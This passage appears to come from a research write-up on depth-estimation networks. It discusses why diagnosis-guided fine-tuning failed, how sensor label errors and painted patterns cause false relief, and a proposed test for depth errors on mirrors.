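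Ali and colleagues conclude that guidance from the diagnosis hurt. It gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, but the errors were about the same as before any fine-tuning. On the training images, the extra weight reduced the error in the targeted regions from 31 to 17 per cent, so the network had apparently memorised them. Errors in the reference measurements may explain why the guidance hurt. About two thirds of the failing pixels labelled as edges would count as correct if the edge were allowed to be two pixels out, and the measured edge may be off by that much. Giving those pixels 119 times the normal weight pushes the network to copy the sensor's mistakes.

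A failed fix is only weak evidence against the explanation that motivated it, since the explanation can be right and the fix badly chosen. The other tests matter more, and they suggest that an explanation of a failure needs evidence from an intervention with a matched control, just as a claim that a model uses a quantity does.

By this standard, the explanation of false relief is partly supported. Editing out the painted pattern removed most of the relief, which shows that the pattern triggers it, but not what in the network or its training is responsible. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because a laser measures a painted pavement as easily as a bare one. Wrong labels also cannot fully explain the errors on mirrors, because Depth Anything V2 replaced real sensor labels with simulated ones and its errors are still 1.7 to 2 times as large inside mirrors as outside.

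The usual explanation for depth errors on mirrors is that the network treats the reflection as a real room. An easy test is to move a chair that the camera sees only in the mirror from one metre to three metres in front of the mirror. If the explanation is right, the chair's predicted depth should increase by about two metres, with the scale and shift fixed using the wall around the mirror. If the network merely does badly on shiny surfaces, the predicted depth need not change with the chair's position.
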